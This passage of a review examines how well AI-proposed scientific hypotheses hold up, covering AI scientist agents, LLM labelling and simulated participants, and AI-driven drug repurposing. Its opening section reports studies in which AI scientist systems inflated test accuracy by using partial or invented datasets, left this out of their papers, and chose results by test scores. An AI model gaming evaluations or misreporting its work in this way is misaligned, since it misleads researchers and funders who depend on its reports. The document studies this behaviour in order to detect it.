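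To detect cheating, the researchers randomly flipped 20% or 30% of the answers in the test data, so a method that had learned the rule perfectly would score about 80% or 70%. Neither system used the test data during training, but in four of 20 runs The AI Scientist v2 reported an accuracy between 97% and 100%. The code and logs showed that the system often used only part of the data or made up a new dataset, and the finished papers sometimes didn't mention this. Agent Laboratory did the same in two runs, once because a synthetic dataset was quicker to work with.

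Both systems also chose which experiments to report partly by their test results. Luo and colleagues gave each system five candidate experiments, then reversed the test scores so that the candidate with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 never picked that candidate before the reversal but picked it 49% of the time afterward. For Agent Laboratory, the share rose from 1% to 10%. Once test data influence which result gets reported, they are no longer held out, and the reported score will be too high.

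An AI auditor then looked for four kinds of flaw in a set of projects, half of which were flawed. Given only the paper, it was right 51% of the time, no better than guessing. With the logs and code as well, it was right 74% of the time and caught 78% of the flawed projects, up from 47%, but it still wrongly flagged 30% of the sound ones. If only 10 of 100 projects were flawed, it would flag about eight of them along with 27 sound ones, so a person would have to check each flag.

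Newer systems may behave better, and a newer auditor would probably do better too. The need for the logs is less likely to change, because a paper that omits 19 failed analyses contains no trace of them. Whoever commissions an analysis should ask beforehand for the full logs and code, then count the tests in them.

### Correct analyses and wrong interpretations

An agent's report combines results from data, claims from the literature, and conclusions drawn from both. Mitchener and colleagues assessed these three kinds of statement separately for Kosmos. They took 102 statements from three reports and asked scientists to check each one with their own analysis or literature search, without seeing the code or papers that Kosmos had cited.

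| Type of statement | Share judged accurate |
|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% |
| Literature | 82.1% |
| Interpretation combining the two | 57.9% |
| All statements | 79.4% |

The percentages are consistent with 47 of 55 analyses, 23 of 28 literature claims and 11 of 19 interpretations. With only 19 interpretations, the 95% confidence interval for that percentage runs from about 36% to 77%. The developers also chose the three reports themselves and described them as representative.

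The interpretations matter most for a research agenda because they are what people fund. People plan five years of work around the claim that a certain pathway protects the brain, not around the fact that one molecule was more abundant in six mice. If a conclusion needs one correct analysis, one correct literature claim and one correct interpretation, and the errors are independent, all three are right only about 41% of the time. A funder who relied on the headline figure of 79.4% would be far too confident in such a conclusion.

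In one run, Kosmos analyzed the data correctly but drew a conclusion the data couldn't support. Given data on chemicals in the brains of cooled mice, it reproduced the effect sizes of an unpublished human analysis almost exactly. Like the human researchers, it concluded that the brain was recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA, but it also concluded that the brain wasn't making new ones. Ruling out new production would require measurements over time, and the data recorded amounts at only a single moment, a limitation Mitchener and colleagues point out.

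The 85.5% means only that another scientist could reproduce the result from the same data, so any bias in those data would affect both analyses. A stricter test is to compare the result with a null model, which predicts what the data would look like without the claimed effect. *When AI Does Science* (2025), an independent evaluation of Kosmos in radiation biology, used this test and treated the system's outputs as preliminary hypotheses.

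### The NHANES papers

Research on NHANES, a large US survey that combines interviews, physical examinations and laboratory tests, shows what happens when many people search the same data without these safeguards. The data are public, and free software can extract them automatically. In *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025) found 341 NHANES papers, in 147 journals, that each linked a single factor, such as vitamin D, to a single health condition. An average of four a year appeared from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in 2024 up to 9 October.

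Depression was the most popular condition, with 28 papers that each reported a significant association with a different factor or measure, and none corrected for the tests in the other papers. When Suchak and colleagues treated the 28 associations as tests on one dataset and applied the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, only 13 remained significant.

This correction is stricter than Benjamini–Hochberg because it allows for any dependence between the tests. All 28 factors would have passed Benjamini–Hochberg, since the largest p-value was 0.044 and the threshold for the last of 28 is 0.05. But that is weak evidence, because the list contains only the successes. If researchers had tried 100 factors and the other 72 showed nothing, Benjamini–Hochberg would also leave 13. Nobody can calculate the right correction from the published papers, because the number of factors researchers actually tried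 is unknown.

The 15 associations that failed may still be real, and the 13 that survived may not be causal. For example, depression may make people exercise less, which would produce a strong association between inactivity and depression in any number of surveys.

Some papers also used only part of the data without a clear reason. Of 14 papers on one measure of inflammation, ten left out available survey years. Two of them linked the measure to diabetes, one using data from 2003 to 2018 and the other from 2017 to 2020, although data existed for 1999 to 2020. Choosing the years gives an analyst many more chances to get a low p-value.

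The counts don't show that AI wrote any particular paper, and easier data extraction or pressure to publish could explain part of the rise. A follow-up study, *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era*, found a similar pattern. It identified 411 papers that studied the same factor and the same outcome as at least one other NHANES paper. Their number rose from 12 in 2022 to 198 in 2024, while the total number of papers using the survey only doubled. Three pairs of factor and outcome were each studied in six papers. Because all six draw on the same survey, they share any flaws in it and shouldn't be counted as independent replications.

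### Why generated data can't confirm a hypothesis

A generative model can produce patient records, cell measurements or survey answers that look like real ones. *Generative AI Could 'Invent' Biological Discoveries That Don't Exist* (Öz, 2026) reports on a *Patterns* article in which the computational biologist Thomas Burger distinguishes two uses of such output. When researchers use it to suggest a drug to test, an error wastes an experiment, but when they use it in place of measurements, the error becomes part of the evidence.

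Generated records contain only what the model learned from earlier data, plus whatever it invented. Suppose 50 real patients show a weak correlation of 0.2 between a protein and a disease score, with a p-value of 0.16. A model trained on those patients could generate 1,000 more with the same correlation, and the p-value would fall below one in a billion even though no one had measured another patient. If the original correlation was due to chance, the generated data would only reproduce it.

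Burger worries more about less visible cases, in which a generative model fills gaps or cleans up signals while real measurements are being processed. The resulting distortion can change the conclusion without leaving anything that looks invented. Some tools provide a warning, such as the low confidence scores that can accompany invented structures from the protein model AlphaFold 3. For other tools, the analyst can rerun the test on the measured values alone and check whether the effect remains.

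Generated data are still useful for testing the pipeline. Researchers can build datasets with a known effect, or with none, and measure how often an agent reaches the right conclusion, as Miao and colleagues did in training Fisher-R1. The results describe the agent's reliability, but testing the hypothesis itself requires real-world data.

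## Testing social science hypotheses on people

Testing a hypothesis about how people think or behave eventually requires data from new participants, whose responses depend heavily on context. One study found that expressing anger at work raises men's status but provokes a backlash against women. Independent teams then designed 27 experiments on the question, including a direct repeat of the original, with 7,665 participants in 23 countries. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) report in *Can large language models help predict results* that the gender bias did not reliably reappear, although the 119 researchers who forecast the results had expected it to.

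Studies also often measure outcomes indirectly. Researchers may want to know whether a message changes what people do, but measure only what people say they believe. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, analysed a climate experiment with 59,508 participants in 62 countries. Belief and pro-environmental action correlated at only 0.11, and the messages that changed belief most were no better than the others at changing action.

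Finally, people can easily explain a result whichever way it goes. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (Sengupta et al., 2026) describes ExperiGen, a system of agents that studied which replies change people's minds on the Reddit forum ChangeMyView. In its log, success falls steadily with delay, from 18.4% in the first hour to 1.3% after a week, with no peak after an initial wait. But its list of validated hypotheses includes the claim that replies work best after 30 minutes to two hours, supposedly because faster ones are rushed. Both claims come from the same data, and either would sound reasonable alone.

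Researchers usually start with existing data, which can eliminate hypotheses that have a simpler explanation. A forecast then helps them decide which of the rest to test first. The main test is a preregistered experiment on new participants. Replicating it in another population shows whether the effect extends beyond the first.

### ExperiGen: from a dataset to an experiment

ExperiGen divides the work between two agents. The Generator proposes a hypothesis, for example, that replies citing evidence change more minds. The Experimenter decides how to measure each feature, what to control for and which test to run, then returns the p-value, the effect size and advice. The Generator uses this feedback to revise the hypothesis over several rounds. Accepted hypotheses go into a bank, which steers later proposals toward new ideas.

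Sengupta and colleagues compared ExperiGen with two earlier systems, HypotheSAEs and HypoGenic, which judge hypotheses mainly by how well they predict. Across ten datasets, ExperiGen found 157 hypotheses that were significant on held-out data after correction for multiple tests, compared with 76 for HypotheSAEs and 37 for HypoGenic. The paper therefore claims that ExperiGen finds two to four times as many. Much of the gain comes from the rounds of revision. Without them, ExperiGen's count fell from 18 to 8 on news headlines and from 16 to 7 on hotel reviews.

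Revision also exposed a confounder, a third factor that creates a misleading association. In speeches from the US Congress, the phrase "I ask unanimous consent" was associated with Republican speakers, and HypotheSAEs treated it as a sign of party. ExperiGen found the same association, then checked who uses the phrase. The phrase speeds up routine business, which the majority party controls, and about 95% of the speeches came from sessions with a Republican majority. Once the analysis included majority status, the association with party almost disappeared. In a Congress with a Democratic majority, Democrats used the phrase more often. Held-out speeches from the original sessions would not have exposed the mistake, because they had the same imbalance.

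When Sengupta and colleagues gave the Experimenter 20 hypotheses from published studies, its default model reached the right conclusion on 70% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones.

Five professors then rated ten of the hypotheses about persuasion, five each, and 88% of the 25 ratings were moderately or strongly novel. The paper's summary describes the 25 ratings as 25 reviewed hypotheses. The ten came from a set that Sengupta and colleagues had already classed as novel, so the 88% shows how often the professors agreed with that classification. When Sengupta and colleagues searched the literature for all of ExperiGen's significant hypotheses, only about 40% had no precedent, so the share of novel hypotheses in the system's full output is probably much lower than 88%.

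Sengupta and colleagues tested one hypothesis, about sign-up forms on a large consumer brand's website, in a field experiment. In the existing data, forms that were centred and had a soft shadow led to sign-ups in 1.08% of sessions, compared with 0.28% for all other forms. Part of that gap was probably due to position on the page, because off-centre forms in the middle of the page led to sign-ups in 0.78% of sessions. They preregistered the hypothesis, and the site showed the new design to a random half of its traffic. The new design got about 15,100 sign-ups and the old one 3,400, an increase of 344%.

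An increase that large is not due to chance, and random assignment rules out differences between the two groups of visitors as the cause. But the experiment compared one whole design with another, so it can't show how much the centring or the shadow contributed. It also covered only one company's site. The professors' ratings don't support its result, because they were about persuasion on Reddit.

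| What the evidence shows | Number of ExperiGen hypotheses |
|---|---|
| Significant on held-out data | 157, from ten datasets |
| Rated by professors for novelty | 10, all about persuasion |
| Supported by a randomised experiment | 1, about web forms |
| Replicated in another population | None reported |

### When a language model labels the data

Testing whether appeals to evidence persuade people requires labelling which comments contain them. ExperiGen uses a language model for this, as many social scientists now do. Random labelling mistakes would mostly hide real effects, but the model can also create false effects if it makes more mistakes in one group than in the other. For example, 20% of the posts in each of two groups might be hostile, but the model might wrongly label an extra 3% of posts as hostile in one group. With 5,000 posts per group, the p-value for this false difference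 would be below 0.001, and labelling more posts would only make it smaller.

*Large Language Model Hacking* measured how often this kind of error changes a conclusion. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues used 37 labelling tasks from social science and 2,361 hypotheses. One hypothesis was that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. They tested each hypothesis with human labels and again with labels from 18 models, then counted how often the conclusions differed.

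| Model | False positives | Misses | Wrong sign | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% | 31.2% |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 25.7% | 32.4% | 5.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 29.9% | 34.4% | 5.6% | 35.0% |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% | 50.3% |

The false positive rate is calculated over hypotheses with no significant effect in the human labels, and the rates of misses and wrong signs are calculated over hypotheses with one. The overall risk is the average of the error rates for these two groups. Larger models missed and reversed fewer effects, but they produced about as many false positives as the smallest model. If 10% of hypotheses were true and GPT-4o's error rates applied, only about 21% of the significant results would be correct.

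The human labels are an imperfect standard, since a weak real effect can fall just short of significance and then count as absent. Results from the models and the human labels disagreed most often near that threshold. But the researchers removed texts on which human annotators disagreed, which probably made the models' task easier. Newer models may also make fewer mistakes, but this is worth checking because small and large models had similar false-positive rates.

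Better prompts helped little, accounting for less than 1% of the explained variation in errors. The best protection against false positives was to discard the model's labels and analyse a human-labelled sample. With 100 human labels, the false-positive rate was about 10%, compared with 30–40% when the researchers mixed human and model labels without a correction. But a sample of 100 misses many real effects. With 50 texts in each group, a test would have about a 21% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 30%.

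Two statistical methods use the human labels to correct for the model's errors. They brought false positives down to the intended level but increased misses by up to 60 percentage points. Even 1,000 human labels, used alone, left an overall risk of error of about 20%. A team that must avoid pursuing false leads should therefore pay for human labels, while one that is only looking for ideas might accept the model's labels and retest whatever it finds.

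Researchers also need to preregister their choice of model and prompt. By choosing among the tested combinations, a researcher could have produced a significant result for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no effect and reversed the direction of 68.3% of the real effects. Restricting the choice to the seven best models still allowed a false positive for 69.7% of the hypotheses with no effect.

### Forecasts and simulated participants

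A language model can estimate an experiment's result in two ways. It can forecast the effect directly from a description of the study, or it can answer the study's questions as a series of simulated participants. In the second case, researchers compare the average answers across conditions.

In an early study that drew a lot of attention to forecasting, Lippert and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 predict 24 effects in the anger experiments. Its averaged forecasts correlated at 0.89 with the results, compared with 0.87 for the 119 researchers and 0.07 for GPT-3.5. But all the effects came from one project, and the people who wrote the prompt knew the results. The correlation also came mostly from differences between the six traits that participants rated, such as warmth and dominance. A forecaster could therefore do well by knowing how anger affects each trait, without knowing anything about gender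 bias.

Later tests were much broader. *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar et al., 2026) used GPT-4 to simulate how Americans would respond in 70 preregistered survey experiments with 469 effects. The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. This held for studies that weren't public when the model's training data ended, so leakage is an unlikely explanation. In 15 megastudies, which test many interventions side by side, the correlations were lower but comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

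The predictions systematically overestimated effect sizes, so samples planned from them will tend to be too small. Detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations with 80% power takes about 1,570 people per group. If the model predicts 0.2, researchers will recruit only about 390 per group, and the experiment will have 29% power to detect the true effect.

In the most recent test, *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave current models the registered plans of economics experiments and scored their forecasts against results published after the models' training data ended. On 862 questions from 21 papers, GPT-6 Astra had a median error of 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 from predicting the average effect in the other papers. The model's forecast ranges were also fairly accurate, and were wider for effects that were harder to predict.

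Some forecasts were still far off. The typical error, weighted toward large misses, was about 0.15 standard deviations, compared with 0.20 for always predicting no effect. Human researchers had thought these experiments worth running, so forecasts may be less accurate for hypotheses proposed by a model.

Simulated participants are particularly prone to showing effects that don't exist. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes a replication of 156 studies in which models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects but also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people. If one model had both rates, a significant simulated result would be no evidence for an effect, because it would be about as likely whether or not the effect existed. Models also reproduce main effects more reliably than interactions, in which one factor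 changes the effect of another, as when an effect depends on context. According to *The AI interviewer*, Cui and colleagues recovered 76% of main effects but only 47% of interactions when they repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4.

Realistic answers don't guarantee accurate effect estimates either. Li and Ji had three small models simulate the participants in the climate experiment. The models predicted individual answers about as well as simple regressions did, with an average error of about 25 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 23 for the regressions. But when estimating the effects of the messages, the models were off by about 9 points and the regressions by about 4. The regressions had the advantage of learning from the human data. Adding examples from similar respondents made the simulated answers more realistic but worsened the effect estimates in eight of nine cases.

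The errors were largest for behaviour. In one model's simulated data, the correlation between belief and action was 0.39, compared with 0.11 among real people, and a prompt based on a psychological theory raised it to 0.75. The model appears to have inferred what people would do partly from what they believe, although people often don't act on their beliefs. *Snake Oil or Panacea?* (Schlegelmilch and Dome, 2026) found a related problem in models that predict behaviour from descriptions of experimental tasks. These models relied on accidental patterns, and under new conditions they sometimes reversed the true relationship. Standard validation didn't detect this.

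A forecast can still help decide which hypotheses to test first. If ten of 100 hypotheses are true and the budget covers 20 experiments, choosing at random would test two true hypotheses on average. Suppose a forecaster predicts an effect for 80% of the true hypotheses and 30% of the false ones, or 35 in total. Choosing 20 of those 35 at random would test between four and five true hypotheses on average.

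That benefit can disappear if the same model proposed the hypotheses, because it may repeat its own mistakes. If it also predicts an effect for 80% of the false hypotheses, 80 hypotheses pass, and eight of them are true. The 20 experiments then test two true hypotheses on average, as before.

Even an excellent forecaster can't confirm a hypothesis, because forecasts and simulated answers contain no new observations of people. Simulated answers also change with the persona, the wording of the prompt, the order of the options and the response format (*Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants*, 2026), so someone who tries enough setups may well find one that supports the hypothesis.

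Simulations are safer to use when preparing an experiment. In *UnexpectedParrots* (2026), researchers read the models' reasoning to find survey questions that different groups might interpret differently, before any human answers them. If a simulation is wrong, the result is some unnecessary editing. Training on real experiments can also improve predictions. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on data from 210 experiments. The model's predictions for unseen studies matched the distribution of human answers 26% better than before this training, and the paper proposes using such models to screen hypotheses.

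### Preregistered experiments run by agents

In *Closing the Empirical Loop*, Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues (2026) had AI agents carry out most of the process of research on human participants. The researchers supplied a visual memory task, a mental rotation task and a questionnaire about how vividly people picture things. The agents proposed hypotheses, ranked them in a tournament, calculated the sample size, wrote the preregistration and drafted the recruitment of online participants. A human checked the draft and launched it. Of the 288 people recruited, 277 provided usable data, which the agents analysed and wrote up as three studies. Computing cost about $114 per study, and payments to participants came to about $4,500.

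The first study asked whether people who remember visual details precisely are also better at mental rotation. The results partly supported two of its five preregistered hypotheses and did not support the other three. Predictions often failed in the other two studies as well.

Wehr and colleagues reasonably argue that these failures are evidence against bias in the procedure. If the agents had biased the analysis toward what they expected, most of the predictions would have succeeded. A procedure that reported full support for 80% of its predictions, whether or not they were true, would report full support for none of five only about once in 3,000 attempts. An unbiased procedure would do so about half the time if 10% of its hypotheses were true and its tests had 80% power. These figures treat the five hypotheses as independent, which they probably weren't, but the difference is large enough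 to hold without that assumption.

The same result is discouraging about the proposals, because the agents' tournament had ranked this idea first and none of its five hypotheses was fully supported. With so few hypotheses, the 95% confidence interval for the rate of full support runs from zero to about 52%, so the true rate could still be respectable. An honest test makes a later success more credible without making the next proposal more likely to be true.

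A failed prediction doesn't always mean that the hypothesis is false. The first study attributed the missing correlation to the "reliability paradox", in which a task produces a dependable average effect but measures differences between people poorly. Memory and rotation ability could be related even though these tasks didn't show it. The third study needed 566 participants by its own calculation, but it used the same 277 people as the first. If the plan aimed for 80% power, the study had only about 50%, so its finding of negligible relationships is weak evidence that none exist.

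Human experts who reviewed the papers found departures from good practice that preregistration had not prevented. The third paper was unclear about whether a threshold was the preregistered 70% or the 65% used in the analysis. The first didn't discuss a significant relationship in its results between memory errors and vividness of imagery. When Wehr and colleagues reran one study five times, the analyses differed considerably but led to the same broad conclusions. That shows some consistency in the agents' work, but it isn't a replication because all the runs used the same data. Explore Science, the company behind the system, funded the research and employs some of the authors.

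A preregistration is useful only if somebody compares it with the paper, which can be difficult. Vivalt used models to extract 14,103 possible questions from 39 registered plans and could match only 5,307 of them to a reported result. These figures show how much a reader has to sort through when a plan doesn't name its main outcome. They don't show that researchers hid results, because many of the unmatched questions were probably minor subgroups or time points that nobody had promised to report.

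The plan for testing an AI-proposed hypothesis should specify one main outcome, the predicted direction, the sample size, the rules for excluding participants and the exact analysis. If a model labels answers or makes forecasts, the plan should also fix its version and prompts. The paper can list any changes to the plan, which are sometimes unavoidable. *Can large language models predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, for example, reports five deviations. The researchers analysed 125 countries instead of the planned 112, then checked that the result also held for countries with complete data. They labelled unplanned analyses as exploratory and reported that their first hypothesis held for two of the four models.

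### Replication in another population

A large experiment in one country can measure an effect precisely there and still be a poor guide to the effect elsewhere. If a message raises sign-ups by 5 percentage points on average across countries, and the effect varies between countries with a standard deviation of 4 points, the message will reduce sign-ups in about one country in ten. Recruiting more people in the first country does not reduce that variation. With 5,000 participants, a team would learn more about the average effect by recruiting 500 people in each of ten countries than by recruiting all of them in one.

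The materials need to vary as well. If every replication uses the same video or questionnaire, an effect that depends on those materials will keep reappearing. The anger experiments avoided this by using videos, audio recordings, written stories and a graphic novel to present different workplace situations. For ExperiGen's web form, a good replication would test the centring and the shadow in separate versions on another company's site. The researchers should also decide beforehand what would count as a failure, so that they can't blame a disappointing result on the new population.

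## Testing medical hypotheses in the laboratory and the clinic

A hypothesis that a drug treats a disease combines several claims. The drug has to act on some process in cells, that process has to drive the disease, enough of the drug has to reach the right tissue at a tolerable dose, and patients have to get better as a result. No single experiment tests all of this, so researchers start with cheap tests that can rule a drug out and spend more on the drugs that remain.

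### What each stage can refute

| Stage | A failure counts against the claim that | A success leaves open whether |
|---|---|---|
| Cell line (cells that multiply indefinitely in a dish) | the drug acts on the process at a usable dose | normal cells respond the same way |
| Primary cells (taken from tissue) or organoids (miniature tissues grown from stem cells) | the effect occurs in more realistic human tissue | the drug would reach that tissue and work in a whole body |
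| Animals | the drug works in a living body at a tolerable dose | the human disease has the same cause as the animals' disease |
| Early trials (phases 1 and 2) | people tolerate the drug and some sign of the disease improves | the improvement lasts and matters to patients |
| Large randomised trial (phase 3) | patients do better with the drug than without it | it works in other kinds of patients, or for the proposed reason |

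Success at one stage often fails at the next because each stage adds something the previous one left out. Results can also disagree regardless of the order of the stages. Drugs that block a protein called EZH2 had reduced liver scarring in two mouse models, but one had no effect on human liver organoids when Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025) tested it in *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*. Mice may scar differently from people, or the organoids may lack something the drug needs, such as immune cells.

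*Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020* (2021), by the American industry group BIO and its partners, estimated how often drug candidates fail in human trials. About 52% of candidates passed phase 1, 29% of those passed phase 2, 58% of those passed phase 3, and regulators approved 91% of the drugs that companies then submitted. Multiplying these rates shows that roughly 92% of the drugs that enter human trials fail, though nearly all of them had looked promising in cells and animals. Phase 2, usually the first serious test of whether a drug works in patients, has the highest failure rate, at about 71%.

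Most of the AI proposals below involve repurposing, or using an existing drug for a new disease. Doctors may already know what dose people tolerate, which saves time and removes some of the risk. But even a drug that was certain to pass phase 1 would have only about a 15% chance of approval if success rates in the later phases stayed the same.

### Breast cancer drug pairs and the choice of controls

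In *Scientific hypothesis generation by large language models* (Abdel-Rehim, Zenil and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 proposed 12 pairs of drugs that might kill a breast cancer cell line while sparing a line of non-cancerous breast cells. All the drugs were for other conditions, such as high cholesterol, alcoholism and worm infections. The team found none of the pairs in the cancer literature and tested all 12.

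Each pair received a synergy score, which is roughly how many percentage points more it inhibited the cells than the better of its two drugs did alone. Three of the 12 pairs, with scores of 4.8, 3.3 and 2.5, beat both positive controls, which are treatments expected to work. One control scored 1.0, and the other, a pair of established breast cancer drugs, scored −2.6. Two drugs can each help patients without adding much to each other's effect in a dish, so these controls were easy to beat on synergy. GPT-4 had chosen them, and Abdel-Rehim and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the controls themselves might have been wiser.

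The researchers then gave GPT-4 a summary of the results and asked for new pairs. Three of the four it proposed had positive synergy scores, though only two scored above 1.0. The first round's 3 of 12 was counted by a stricter standard, and five of those 12 pairs had positive scores. If both rounds had the same underlying success rate, at least three of the eight positive pairs would fall in the second round about 28% of the time by chance, so the improvement is weak evidence that GPT-4 learned from the results.

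The team also retested three pairs from the first round. All three stayed positive, though one dropped from 2.5 to 1.1. The team did not retest the top pair, the antifungal drug itraconazole with the blood pressure drug atenolol. GPT-4's explanation for this pair was that itraconazole would damage the cancer cells' membranes. Itraconazole damages fungal membranes by blocking production of ergosterol, a molecule human cells don't make. GPT-4 got this right when asked directly.

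So the hypothesis with the highest score in the study included a wrong explanation. Testing whether two drugs work together provides little evidence about why they do. A laboratory that responded to this result by studying membranes would be basing its research on the false part of the hypothesis.

### Liver fibrosis: Co-Scientist's picks against a scientist's

Gary Peltz, a geneticist at Stanford, asked Co-Scientist how epigenomic changes might contribute to liver fibrosis, the scarring that can lead to liver failure. Epigenomic changes alter gene activity without altering the genes themselves. Co-Scientist proposed blocking three kinds of protein: HDACs, BRD4 and DNMT1. For comparison, Peltz chose two other targets from the literature, EZH2 and SMARCA2/4.

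Guan, Peltz and colleagues triggered scarring in the liver organoids with a signalling protein, TGFβ, and added a drug at the same time. The drugs that block HDACs and BRD4 prevented scarring without poisoning the cells. The DNMT1 drug was toxic and didn't prevent scarring, and neither drug for Peltz's targets worked.

Google DeepMind's *Uncovering repurposed medicines to fight liver fibrosis* (2026) presents this as two successes out of three for Co-Scientist and none out of two for Peltz. If the two sources were equally good, this result would arise by chance 30% of the time, because three of the ten possible pairs of targets belong entirely to Co-Scientist. The experiment therefore can't establish that Co-Scientist was better, though it may well have been.

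The comparison was also uneven. The team tried three drugs against BRD4 but only one against each of Peltz's targets, and a single drug can fail because of its dose or chemistry even if the target is right. Peltz's targets had to differ from Co-Scientist's, so he got no credit for ideas that both might have had. Experts had selected Co-Scientist's three targets from its 15 top-ranked proposals, according to *Science Research Proposals Made to Order*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Co-Scientist's score therefore partly reflects human judgement.

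The experiment was a much better test of the drugs themselves. Three drugs already known to prevent scarring in the laboratory's organoids did so again, which shows that the assay was working. All three BRD4 drugs also worked, so the effect probably comes from blocking BRD4 rather than from a quirk of one compound.

The cancer drug vorinostat, which blocks HDACs, received the most attention. Google DeepMind writes that it blocked 91% of "a damage response that can drive liver scarring". TGFβ had changed how accessible the DNA was around 636 genes, and vorinostat reduced the number of these changes by 91%, which is not the same as reducing scarring by 91%. A BRD4 drug reduced them by only 43% and still prevented scarring, so the percentage is a poor guide to how well a drug works.

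The team added the drugs at the same time as TGFβ, so the experiment mainly tested whether the drugs prevent new scarring, but many patients already have scars when they are diagnosed. A few earlier studies had reported that vorinostat reduced liver injury or fibrosis in rodents, so Co-Scientist had proposed a neglected idea that already had some support.

### Leukaemia and the missing denominators

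Co-Scientist also looked for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. The DeepLearning.AI article reports that experts received the 30 highest-ranked proposals and chose five drugs for testing, three of which killed leukaemia cells. *Eye on AI* (2026), from the American Association for Cancer Research (AACR), also reports three successes out of five, but gives 30 as the number of experts, not proposals. The number of drugs tested is therefore more certain than the number of proposals they were chosen from. Co-Scientist may have generated far more proposals in total, since Google DeepMind says the system can explore thousands of research directions.

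If the pool did contain 30 proposals, nobody tested 25 of them, so the three successes reflect the experts' choices as well as Co-Scientist's.

The best-known candidate is KIRA6, which blocks an enzyme that cells use to cope with stress. It killed leukaemia cells at doses up to 18 times lower than those that harmed healthy cells, according to Clinical Laboratory International's *Co-Scientist and Robin AI agents deliver validated leukaemia and eye disease drug* (2026). This difference matters because a compound that kills every kind of cell would be too toxic to use as a treatment.

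KIRA6 may not have been one of the five drugs the experts chose. Clinical Laboratory International reports that Co-Scientist nominated it without additional human input, and Google's original announcement, *Accelerating scientific breakthroughs with an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis and Natarajan, 2025), calls it one of three novel candidates. If those three formed a separate batch, the overall count for leukaemia is not three out of five. All these results come from cell lines, and the treatments still need rigorous preclinical and clinical assessment, according to the journal's press release (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2026).

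### Robin and dry macular degeneration

Robin, developed by the non-profit FutureHouse, had to choose a disease process to target as well as a drug for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. It proposed boosting phagocytosis, the process by which cells engulf and digest debris, in the retinal pigment epithelium. This layer of cells supports the eye's light sensors.

*Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes two rounds of tests in a line of these cells. Robin proposed and ranked 30 candidate drugs, and the team tested the top five. One of these, Y-27632, increased phagocytosis by blocking enzymes called ROCK. Robin used the results to propose more drugs, and the team tested ten of them. The best was ripasudil, another ROCK blocker, which doctors in Japan use to treat glaucoma.

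The first round may have tested five drugs or ten. *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025), FutureHouse's announcement, gives ten instead of five. The preprint's methods section lists 21 compounds. Two rounds of ten would account for all 21, counting both drugs in one combination, but rounds of five and ten would account for only 16. The team may have tested 15 candidates in total, or 20. Calculating a confirmation rate would also require a pass or fail for each candidate, judged by a threshold the team set beforehand.

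The estimated size of ripasudil's effect depends on who analysed the data. Robin's analysis agent found a 7.5-fold increase in phagocytosis, while a human analysis of the same data found a 1.75-fold one. According to Clinical Laboratory International, the version later published in *Nature* gives 1.89-fold. Ghareeb and colleagues note that analysts differ in which cells they count. The human analyst also subtracted background signal, but the preprint describes that signal as minimal, so subtracting it doesn't explain the gap.

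The experiment also can't show that ripasudil is better than Y-27632, because the cells received ripasudil at five times the concentration. Ghareeb and colleagues say that a definitive comparison would need other doses and longer treatment. The team also fed the cells fluorescent beads, which were easier to get, instead of the debris from light-sensing cells that Robin had suggested. Cells that engulf more beads may not clear more of the debris that matters in the disease.

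Outside scientists questioned how original the idea was. Konrad Kording, a neuroscientist at the University of Pennsylvania, told Tran in *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness* that anyone in the field would have recognised it as a meaningful hypothesis. FutureHouse replied that it knew of nobody who had proposed ROCK blockers for the dry form of the disease. But Robin's literature search had found a paper reporting that Y-27632 improves phagocytosis in these cells, so the first round partly confirmed a known effect.

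In a commentary on both *Nature* papers, Olivier Elemento of Weill Cornell Medicine observed that the confirmed hypotheses largely recombine known facts. This limits their novelty but probably helps in testing, since a proposal that combines two established effects is more likely to be true than a guess. By May 2026, FutureHouse had also reported validating its hypothesis in primary human retinal cells, one stage beyond the cell line.

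### What the small counts allow

The 95% confidence intervals below show how little these counts reveal about each system's long-run success rate.

| Test | Passed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's first breast cancer pairs, scoring above both controls | 3 of 12 | 5% to 57% |
| GPT-4's second set, with a positive score | 3 of 4 | 19% to 99% |
| Co-Scientist's fibrosis targets | 2 of 3 | 9% to 99% |
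| Peltz's fibrosis targets | 0 of 2 | 0% to 84% |
| Co-Scientist's leukaemia drugs, as chosen by experts | 3 of 5 | 15% to 95% |

The finding that 60% of the leukaemia drugs worked is consistent with a system that is right anywhere from one time in five to nine times in ten. It therefore gives a funder almost no basis to budget for six successes in the next ten.

These intervals account only for chance. They are calculated as if the tested candidates were a random sample of what a system proposes, which is rarely true. Three other problems tend to inflate reported confirmation rates.

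Expert selection can raise the reported success rate of an AI system's proposals. Suppose six of 30 proposals would pass, and experts choose five that include three of the six. The laboratory then reports a 60% success rate, although the rate is 20% for the whole list and 12% for the 25 untested proposals. Expert selection is a sensible way to spend a small budget, but the AI system doesn't deserve all the credit for the result, because the same experts might have found three working drugs in a list drawn from a pharmacy catalogue.

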